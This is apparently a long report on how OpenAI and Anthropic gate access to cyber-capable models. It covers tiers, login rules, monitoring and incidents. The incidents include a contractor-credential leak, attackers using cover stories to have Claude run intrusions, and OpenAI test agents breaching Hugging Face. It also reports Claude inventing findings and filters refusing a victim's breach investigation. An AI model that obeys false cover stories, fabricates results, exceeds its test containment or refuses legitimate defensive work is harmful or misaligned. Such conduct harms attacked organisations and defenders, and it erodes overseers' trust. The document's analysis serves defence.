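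All of Daybreak's controls are off by default, even after a company is approved. The owner of the company's workspace turns Daybreak on for chosen roles. For software that calls the model directly through its programming interface (API), the owner of the API account turns it on for a particular project. An employee using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, must also turn on a separate switch before making a request. A company can therefore give its malware analysts relaxed safeguards while all other employees, and the customer-service department's agents, keep the standard ones.

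A thief who took over an approved account could skip all of these checks, so OpenAI has tightened its login rules three times. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on stronger account security. Organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on (one company login for many services) resisted phishing. In July, *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that members of the programme had to log in to ChatGPT with hardware-backed passkeys. By 1 September, every individual Daybreak account needed a physical security key. These keys work only with the genuine site, so a criminal who captures a password on a fake login page still cannot get in.

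Security keys work better for people logging in than for software calling an API. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* pointed out that if every API call required a key, an authorised person would have to be present, which would disrupt automated testing and emergency work. If the key is needed only at the start of a session, someone who steals the session can continue without it. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI adds a check that doesn't require anyone to be present. By default, the API accepts requests only from IP addresses that the customer has listed in advance.

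In August OpenAI corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts that the fault had affected. It apologised and invited some of those users to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. An applicant who failed verification at that time could not retry or appeal, and support staff could not override or explain the result. A vendor has some reason not to explain a rejection, since an impostor could learn from the explanation, but an honest applicant has no way to correct a mistake.

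### Anthropic's Glasswing and its three tiers

Anthropic began with a much smaller group, launching Project Glasswing in April with about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. It gave them Claude Mythos Preview, its first Mythos model. On 2 June it announced about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries. Anthropic explains in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose them because an attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and makers of software that many other organisations rely on.

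Anthropic declined to name the 150 additional groups to which it offered Mythos access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the groups included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Outsiders therefore could not see how Anthropic had applied its published general criteria.

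Security teams outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's weaker Opus and Sonnet models. In October the company merged the two schemes and kept the name Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that its public models "block most cyber work" and describes three tiers for defenders, each of which includes a Mythos model.

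Defense Access covers work such as responding to incidents, analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access, named after groups that attack their own organisation or a client's to test its defences, adds penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and demand has pushed reviews beyond the two-week target. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and transfers between banks. It allows 25 users and has no target review time, because Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Glasswing's members move into this tier without a new review for current models.

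Anthropic's filters would probably stop a user who asked one of its public models to demonstrate the published flaw from OpenAI's example, because Anthropic treats exploit development as high-risk dual use. A team with Defense Access could expect help confirming that its own servers were vulnerable. Using the demonstration in a penetration test would require Red Team Access, or Specialized Access if the target were a power grid's control systems.

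Anthropic also asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual shows a passport or other photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic uses Persona for these checks, as OpenAI does. For Red Team Access, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) accepts several kinds of proof from a penetration-testing firm, including a recent credit for finding a catalogued vulnerability or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without any of these can still qualify if it has at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

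Some applicants face a harder review regardless of the evidence they provide. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the risk that somebody could compel an organisation to hand over its access as one reason for refusal. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, since these might pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses. OpenAI, by contrast, counts defence and law-enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users.

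### Findings without access to the model

Anthropic also offers Mythos's abilities to customers who never use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model towards harm. In Claude Security, each vulnerability Mythos finds comes with a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix, which a person must approve. Customers cannot ask Mythos follow-up questions. To work on a fix interactively, they use Claude Code with whatever models their organisation already has.

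With direct access to an unfiltered model, the thief with a copy of the online shop's code could ask the model to find the missing check, write a script that collects other people's orders, and then deal with whatever stopped the script. Claude Security would answer only the first request, so the thief would have to write the exploit with another tool.

How much protection comes from withholding the exploit depends on the flaw. The shop's missing check is so easy to exploit that a thief needs little more than a description of it. Browser flaws are far harder to exploit, as Opus 4.8's poor results on Firefox showed, so an attacker who has only the description still has most of the work to do. Anthropic intends the product for code that the customer owns, but anybody can copy open-source code into an account, so a scan could still show an attacker where to look.

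Anthropic and OpenAI let other companies build on their models in similar ways. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, a security firm's own staff run the model and the client receives only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. In a constrained product, clients use a tool built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic now accepts applications for both, but not yet for products that let clients write their own prompts. OpenAI offers partners two comparable routes. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the approved partner, such as Accenture or CrowdStrike, has access to the underlying models but the client does not.

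This arrangement has an advantage over a vendor's own filters because the partner has the client's contract and so can judge whether a task is authorised, provided it checks.

### What an approved organisation promises

Users' central duty is to have permission for their tests. Daybreak customers may test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit authorisation to test. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which every approved user must accept, also forbids dual-use work "in excess of granted authorization", so a tester with permission to attack one server would break the policy by moving on to another without permission. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

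Neither company can easily verify that a system's owner has agreed to a test, since neither receives the owner's consent. The testing team gives its confirmation when it applies for access, perhaps months before a particular test. Monitoring can detect suspicious activity, such as one account attacking dozens of unrelated companies, but a busy testing firm might look much the same.

An approved organisation must also use its access only for its own work unless the vendor agrees otherwise. Daybreak customers may not resell their access, build it into a product or run outsiders' requests through it unless they join the partner programme. Anthropic requires members to get separate approval for each service they offer to clients and to name a company officer who signs off on it. It can remove members that skip this step. A vendor can enforce part of the rule by requiring separate projects for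 internal and customer traffic, but it would struggle to catch a consultant who pasted a client's code into an internal project, because the request would look like an employee checking the company's own software.

Account security is easier to check, at least where the vendor runs the login. In Anthropic's developer console, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. If an organisation exceeds its limit on Red Team or Specialized users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic also requires background checks and organisation-controlled devices for those tiers, but relies on the organisation to attest that it meets these requirements.

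| Requirement | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic's programme | What the vendor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry tier | Blue: individuals and organisations | Defense: individuals and organisations | Identity and business records |
| Offensive work | Red: organisations only | Red Team and Specialized: organisations only | Public records; accreditations where the tier asks for them |
| Targets | Only systems the user owns or may test | Authorised work only | Very little |
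| Serving clients | Through the partner programme | Separate approval for each service | Account set-up, some traffic |
| Account security | Physical keys for individuals; single sign-on for Red | Multi-factor login and short-lived API keys; more for higher tiers | Login settings, but not background checks |
| Administrators | An owner turns access on | An administrator assigns it on most business accounts | Who changed the settings |
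| Records | Zero data retention by separate arrangement | Retention required unless exempt | Retained traffic |

Customers who buy a model through a cloud company still have to meet these conditions. Those who use Claude on Google's Agent Platform have to link their Google project to Anthropic's verification portal, accept a safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. Microsoft Foundry customers have to link their subscription before they apply. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which Anthropic normally requires, so Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from data retention. Customers who want to use OpenAI's cyber models on Bedrock still need OpenAI's approval.

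The vendors leave much of an agent's containment to the customer. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to specify which systems and actions are authorised. It also strongly encourages them to use a mode in which Codex checks risky actions before carrying them out. These are recommendations, whereas the login rules are conditions of access, so an organisation can pass every identity check and still give an agent far more access than the job needs.

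The terms make the customer responsible if something goes wrong. OpenAI tells approved users to keep their work within the approved scope, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Losing access is a serious penalty for a firm that depends on the model, but it does not help the owner of a system the firm has already damaged.

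### What the head start has produced

The main argument for selective access is that it gives defenders time. Anthropic wanted the owners of important software to find and fix its flaws before other companies released equally capable models with weaker protections. By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

The later figures are larger. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. From April to October, Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself and turned up another 5,500. Over 33,000 of the flaws now carry a high or critical rating. The 129,000 comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic believes the true figure is at least five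 times higher. Outsiders cannot check the count or the estimate, because most of the flaws are in the partners' own software.

Few repairs, however, appear in the public record. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's ledger of findings in open-source software, where only 217 of 37,966 findings (0.6%) were labelled "fixed". The ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck also objected that Anthropic's free scanning service leaves volunteers to work out which reports are right. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the service did not describe vulnerabilities.

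Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's figures and found the criticism only partly sound. The ledger covers flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects, so it omits those that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The 217 fixes are therefore a poor measure of Glasswing as a whole, though they are a fair warning about open source, where a few volunteers may have to deal with thousands of reports.

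The value of the head start depends on how fast organisations can patch. A large software company can assign engineers to its findings immediately, but a volunteer project may take months, and attackers may have comparable models by then. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Its new Cyber Mission offers open-source projects both scans and proposed patches, and sends engineers to help the defenders of power grids and water systems.

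### Should vendors choose the defenders?

Selective access also gives the vendors a new kind of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure. They now compete for access to models as well, and a firm that is refused access may lose clients to a rival that has it. The vendors, meanwhile, can make money from their most powerful models without releasing them to the general public.

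Fouad Matin of OpenAI raised the same concern in April, telling reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Two days after Axios reported his comment, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 of the first organisations in its expanded programme, including eight banks and investment firms and several of the largest security companies. These organisations defend systems that millions of people use, which was a good reason to start with them, but they were also among the organisations best able to defend themselves without help.

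Both companies have since given many more defenders access. By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had Daybreak approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Anthropic now takes applications for Defense Access from individual researchers and open-source maintainers. These changes substantially address the complaint about everyday defensive work, but they help penetration testers working alone less, because neither company accepts individual applications for its offensive tiers.

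Money is another barrier, and OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support. It wants defenders with few resources, such as water utilities, community banks and local governments, to be using the subsidised access within about six months, starting in the United States. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help to secure open-source software. Credits pay for use of the model but not for staff, so a town with no security engineer needs training more than it needs credits. OpenAI has started a pilot with MS-ISAC, which supports the cyber defences of American public bodies. The pilot combines access with guided training.

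Organisations that would never apply for verified access can still use cyber-capable models through security products. More than 35 products and services from OpenAI's partners now use the Daybreak models, and a hospital can buy one of these products without passing OpenAI's checks or employing a red team. But the hospital gets only the functions the partner has built, and OpenAI still decides which security companies become partners.

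These measures make access less scarce, but they leave the decision with the companies. An independent appeals process would address the objection more directly, as would published figures on how many applicants each company refuses and why. The US government also takes part in decisions about Specialized Access, Anthropic's most sensitive tier. That gives those decisions some public authority, though only for Americans. A European grid operator that wants to use this tier to test its own control systems has to satisfy a foreign government as well as a foreign company.

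## Two cases of use that vendor controls failed to prevent

Verified access works only if the person using an approved account is the one the vendor approved and has told the truth about their work. In April 2026, people Anthropic had not admitted to Project Glasswing reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview for two weeks through a contractor's access. In September 2025, Anthropic caught a group of spies who had working Claude accounts and had lied about what they were doing.

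### The Mythos Preview leak

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and used it regularly since. They belonged to a Discord channel that collects information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

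Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, who feared reprisals. It also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access in April, but weaker evidence of when it got in or what it had done with the model.

An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed only that the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through the environment of a third-party supplier. The spokesperson said it had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond that supplier or affected Anthropic's own systems. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026) added that a small number of outside firms help Anthropic develop its models.

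Bloomberg, not Anthropic, reported how the group got in. According to the summary of that reporting in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. Information from a data breach at the AI training start-up Mercor helped the group find the model.

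The source said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity, reportedly because offensive tasks might have exposed the group. The group described its motive as curiosity. The source also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. If the source belonged to the group or was close to it, they had a reason to make its conduct sound harmless.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, two days after the story broke, that the group reportedly still had access. According to the trade site VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed how the users got in, whether it had shut them out, or whether they had tried the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation since.

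Anthropic's later threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and states that the company found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models. This finding is consistent with the source's account, but it depends on the kind of monitoring that the group was reportedly trying to avoid.

### Why one contractor was enough

The contractor was apparently not one of the defenders Anthropic had selected for Glasswing. Outside firms that evaluate a model also need access to it, so a vendor that chooses its customers carefully can still lose control of access through a supplier.

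David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The reported access did not come through a partner, but his reasoning applies to contractors too. Lindner also concluded that China must already have broken in. His only argument was that a random Discord group had managed it, which makes a Chinese intrusion plausible but doesn't show that one happened.

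The risk of an outsider gaining access grows quickly with the number of organisations. If each organisation had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in each year (an invented figure), the yearly chance of at least one failure would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200, roughly the number that Insurance Journal reported after the June expansion. Halving the risk at all 200 would still leave a 63% chance. These calculations assume that failures are independent, which real ones are not, because organisations share software and suppliers. But an outsider still needs only one organisation to fail, and gets the same model whichever one it is.

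Anthropic's misuse classifiers could have done little about this group because it reportedly made no dangerous requests. A request to tidy up a web page looks the same whether it comes from an approved evaluator or the evaluator's friends. Anthropic's statement refers to a report of unauthorised access, which suggests but doesn't prove that the company learned of the problem from journalists.

Controls on the credentials would have been more useful. A vendor can tie a contractor's login to particular devices or network addresses, limit it to the model the contractor is testing, and investigate unusual logins. Anthropic has not said which of these measures it had in place. If the source's claim about other unreleased models is true, the credentials seem to have given more access than necessary.

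Only the contractor could supervise its own staff. Even the hardware keys that OpenAI now requires don't stop an employee who logs in properly and then lets others use the session. To prevent that, the contractor has to decide which employees need access, record how they use it, and act when an employee's activity doesn't match their work.

The Next Web blamed the leak as much on the supplier's security as on Anthropic's governance. It seems fair to blame both, though not equally. Anthropic chose the supplier and decided what the supplier's credentials could access, and the supplier had no say over how dangerous the model was.

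### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the earlier case to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without needing anyone else's credentials. It targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

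The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, but Claude could not check who the attackers were or whether the targets had agreed to the tests. Each task also looked legitimate by itself.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, or the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

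Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but people made most of the decisions that mattered. It based this estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, faster than any human team could have typed them.

Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers down. It often exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it is probably a smaller one now, given GPT-6.2 Astra's success against AISI's simulated company network.

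Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 from the attackers' sustained activity. Over the next ten days it traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The group had broken into several organisations before it was detected, but Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot work out how long the group went unnoticed.

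Closing the accounts did not remove the attackers from the networks they had already entered, which only the organisations that owned those networks could do. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams, which could carry on without Claude.

Outsiders can check very little of this account. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish its evidence for blaming the Chinese state or the data behind the 80 to 90% estimate. It also published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses) that other defenders use to search their own systems for the same attackers. A company may have good reasons to protect its customers' and the victims' identities, but security firms routinely publish indicators of compromise, and without them defenders could not easily act on the warning. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since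 it argued that the abilities the spies had used made Claude crucial for defence.

An internal AI policy could not have prevented the misuse, because the attackers were the account holders. Before the campaign reached its targets, only Anthropic could have stopped it. It could have refused this kind of work to anyone who had not proved their identity and purpose, which is close to what it now does with Fable's filters and the Cyber Verification Program. A spy agency could still set up a real company and apply, but this would take time and leave records. In 2025 Anthropic responded by improving its cyber classifiers and starting work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

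The targets also had some ability to protect themselves, because the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security testing tools, and ordinary defences help against these. Most of the 30 or so targets seem to have kept the attackers out, although some may have avoided a breach only because Anthropic closed the accounts in time.

### What vendors reported in 2026

By 2026 much smaller groups were running campaigns of this size. Anthropic's September report describes one French-speaking activist who used Claude against European political parties, news outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, pursuing 42 targets and getting into at least 14. A year earlier, a well-resourced group that Anthropic linked to a state had attacked about 30 targets and succeeded against a handful.

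Another group, working in Chinese, targeted about 50 organisations, and two of its operators were undergraduates. The group had Claude search for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock, and one of its automated processes produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) reports that investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was behind it, but that Anthropic no longer considers this sign reliable.

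Google described a similar change. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Three months earlier, the group had mainly emphasised productivity gains in tasks such as researching targets and writing malware. The May report also describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. They planned to use it against many systems at once, but Google found it and alerted the software's maker. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code and doesn't think its own model, Gemini, was involved.

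In that case, Google could study the finished exploit but could not see the conversation that produced it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Each vendor then sees only a few of the requests, which may look harmless on their own.

Banning accounts has also become less effective, since a ban barely hinders a group that can replace an account within minutes. Google found attackers using automated systems to open accounts in bulk and switch between them, often exploiting free trials to reduce their costs.

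Vendors have changed their detection methods in response. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users stood out more for how they organised AI systems to work together than for their technical skill. Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its probes to look for this behaviour.

Its September report is also easier to check than the one on GTG-1002. It includes indicators of compromise for several groups, and Microsoft had already published its own account of part of a Russian espionage campaign that the report describes. Other defenders can compare these details with what they find on their own networks.

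Even good detection may come too late for the first victims. In one breach of a business software company, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another, they used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A vendor that recognises an attacker after several days can protect later targets, but these companies would already have lost their data or control of their systems.

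Anthropic found that none of these cyber cases involved Mythos or Fable, which is an encouraging sign for its stricter safeguards. But by the end of August, Fable had been out for less than three months and had been offline for nearly three weeks of that time. The attackers also did serious damage with the weaker Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, so they may have had little need to get past Fable's filters.

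None of these reports can show how often safeguards fail, because vendors can describe only the misuse they have found. If another 100 accounts did similar things unnoticed, the 832 that Anthropic banned would be 89% of the total, but if another 8,000 did, they would be only 9%. The published case studies are even less representative, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. A rise in reported cases could mean that misuse has increased, that detection has improved, or both.

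### Attackers on other people's accounts

Stolen API keys played a much larger role in 2026. An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request so the vendor can identify and bill the right account. Anyone who copies the key can use the model as that customer.

The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys during several intrusions. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Security Affairs, summarising Google's findings from February, described a black market in which criminals resell such keys.

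According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, use computing that somebody else pays for, and make the activity appear to come from the legitimate customer. The last of these is the most serious problem for a vendor, because an account with a long, innocent history attracts less suspicion than a new one. If the victim were a penetration-testing firm with verified access, even requests for exploits might look normal.

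A Russian-speaking criminal with a record of extortion, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020, broke into an AI company's system for evaluating models and stole its keys for several vendors' services. The same person then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. More than a dozen approaches failed. The criminal was looking for a route similar to the one the Discord group reportedly used in April, when it reached Mythos through an evaluator.

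Anthropic stressed that in every case it described, the thieves had stolen the keys from customers, not from its own systems. Many customers had exposed their keys by accident, for example in public code or mobile apps. A vendor cannot control where customers store their keys or which employees and programs can read them, so Anthropic was right to advise customers to protect them as carefully as the credentials for their most important systems.

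A vendor can still limit the damage after a key is stolen. It can issue keys that expire quickly, or accept them only from network addresses the customer has listed, as OpenAI does by default for GPT-6 Cyber. It can also look for sudden changes in how a customer uses the model, for example when a retailer's software that normally answers questions about deliveries starts testing other companies' login systems.

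The customer can often notice less obvious misuse more easily than the vendor. It knows which of its programs should be calling the model, when, and roughly at what cost, whereas the vendor has to guess this from past traffic. A company that checks its usage records might spot a thief from a few hundred unexplained requests on a Sunday night, but if it looks only at the total on its monthly bill, the theft could continue for several weeks.

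Customers can also lose their credentials to fraudulent resellers. One group that Anthropic investigated advertised cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent buyers' requests to a different model. It also installed software that stole buyers' Anthropic login details, which it then sold to other resellers. Anthropic could ban the accounts it identified, but it could not stop a customer's employee from installing the reseller's software.

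## The Hugging Face breach: defenders refused by vendor safeguards

Attackers have got past vendors' safeguards with stolen keys or false cover stories. In July 2026, the same kind of safeguards hindered a victim investigating an attack. Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse after an intrusion, but the commercial models it tried first refused much of the work. Its security team did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, running on Hugging Face's own machines.

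### The attack and the evidence it left

The attack began on 9 July and ended on 13 July, after the security team cut off the attacker's network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire intrusion and had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

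Hugging Face published a fuller forensic account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The Italian technology company noze summarised it in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, 44% of them from the Saturday. Several security tools had picked up signs of the attack while it was happening, but Hugging Face had not ranked the alerts highly enough to recognise them as parts of one intrusion. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

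The agent had opened five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of AI models' hacking skills. It had also read an internal database, though network records ruled out bulk copying. For a time it could have changed Hugging Face's source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes. The models and datasets that customers use were unaffected.

At one minute per action, reaching these conclusions by hand would have taken 293 hours (more than seven working weeks), and the company needed to know much sooner which credentials to revoke. The attacker had also disguised its traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding it. A company that relied on that search could have left most of the stolen credentials working.

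On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, which it was running with reduced safeguards in an internal test of cyber abilities. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and accepted that it needed stronger containment and monitoring during tests. It cut off its researchers' access to the prototype and tightened controls on its infrastructure, which slowed research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

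### What the hosted models refused

Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned only "frontier models behind commercial APIs". Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the later account identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". According to noze, the safeguards treated reverse-engineering an exploit (working out what the attack code does) the same as launching one.

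Fable had returned to the market with stricter filters eight days before the attack. The Stack quoted Anthropic's explanation that a request had to "look very clearly safe" to avoid triggering the filters. A log full of attack commands would never meet that standard. Opus, the fallback for requests that Fable's filters flag, also refused much of this work.

Anthropic's published categories don't make clear how its filters should have treated the investigation. An investigator who finds an exploit in a log and asks how it works falls between log analysis, which Fable should allow, and exploit development, which it should block.

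GLM-5.2 did the work that Opus and Fable had refused. Hugging Face used it to decode the disguised traffic, unpack the attacker's code and build an interface for browsing the recorded actions. The company estimated that AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it went to an outside company.

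Hugging Face says that a separate alert-sorting system, which also uses language models, had detected the intrusion before the refusals, which came when the team started to analyse the logs. The refusals made the investigation harder, but there is no sign that they let the attack go further. The disclosure gives no figure for the time lost. Some early coverage made the refusals sound more decisive than they were. The headline of AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, credits the Chinese model with helping to stop the attack.

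### Why a content filter stops investigators

Suppose somebody has broken into the online shop with the missing check, and the shop's log contains the script that collected other people's orders. The owner pastes the script into a model and asks what it does and which records it could reach. A thief who has bought the same script and wants to adapt it would paste the same text and ask the same questions. The model can't help the owner without explaining how the attack works, and the thief needs the same explanation.

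A script doesn't show whether the person submitting it is an attacker or a victim investigating the attack. The victim could explain that they are investigating, but the spies Anthropic caught in 2025 also claimed to be doing defensive work. AsiaOne cited such deception as one reason AI companies hesitate to relax their safeguards.

Investigating a breach is also far more likely to set off a filter than most other legitimate security work. A programmer might paste something suspicious into a model once a month, but nearly every request in an investigation contains attack material. A classifier that interferes with only a few per cent of sessions across all customers can therefore block most requests from a company investigating a break-in.

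Hugging Face's method probably made this worse, because its analysis agents worked through the log automatically and sent large volumes of exploit code and attack commands. Anthropic's cyber classifier and vendors' account monitoring both respond to long runs of suspicious activity, so an honest investigator may look more like an attacker the longer the investigation lasts.

A filter could work better if it gave more weight to the model's answer than to the evidence a responder submits. For example, a responder may ask which passwords appear in a log. Even if the log contains an exploit, the answer is just a list of passwords, so the filter could allow it and still block new attack code. This would not help with every request, because investigators sometimes need to rebuild part of an attack to confirm what it did or to check that a repair works.

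Even writing about the incident could set off the filters. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that when he asked Fable 5 to proofread an article about the incident, it passed the request to a weaker model.

### Would verified access have helped?

OpenAI and Anthropic had verified-access programmes before the attack, but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the breach. When Reuters asked whether safeguards were hindering security work, OpenAI pointed to the blog post announcing Hugging Face's admission, and Anthropic did not immediately respond.

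Advance approval would probably have helped with some of the refused work, because the vendor would have known that the account belonged to a defender, which it could not tell from the logs. Applying during the attack would probably have been too late. Even under Anthropic's current target of deciding Defense Access applications within two days, a decision could have taken nearly half of the four-and-a-half-day intrusion.

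It is less clear how much of the blocked work approval would have allowed. Hugging Face blamed the vendors' "safety guardrails", a term that covers both classifiers and trained refusals. Approval may remove only the classifiers, as Daybreak Blue did on GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving the trained refusals in place. Even then, a model that refuses to write an attack might still explain one.

The programmes have since moved closer to what Hugging Face needed. Both entry tiers now cover malware analysis, and Anthropic's also covers incident response. Neither guarantees an answer during an emergency, and Blue does not relax the safeguards on OpenAI's strongest public model.

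Even with relaxed safeguards, there would have been other reasons to keep a model in-house. Evidence from a break-in may contain working passwords and customers' data, and sending it to a vendor that retains traffic creates another copy to protect. A hosted model can also become unavailable. If the attack had come three weeks earlier, Fable would have been offline under the US government's order, and no approval from Anthropic would have restored access.

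Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible for the attack until after Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's models for the investigation, it would have been sending the evidence to the company whose agents had attacked it, before either company knew of OpenAI's involvement. This will rarely happen, but a victim often doesn't know at first who the attacker is or which suppliers the attack involves.

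Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and vet a capable model before an incident, one they can run themselves. Four days later, one of its employees published instructions in *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026). noze recommended that organisations name a model in their incident plan to use when the usual one refuses, and test it in advance. An organisation can also apply for verified access to a hosted model, which may be more capable, but a model on its own machines remains available whatever a vendor or government decides.

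The company wrote in its disclosure, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." It sent its feedback to the vendors concerned.

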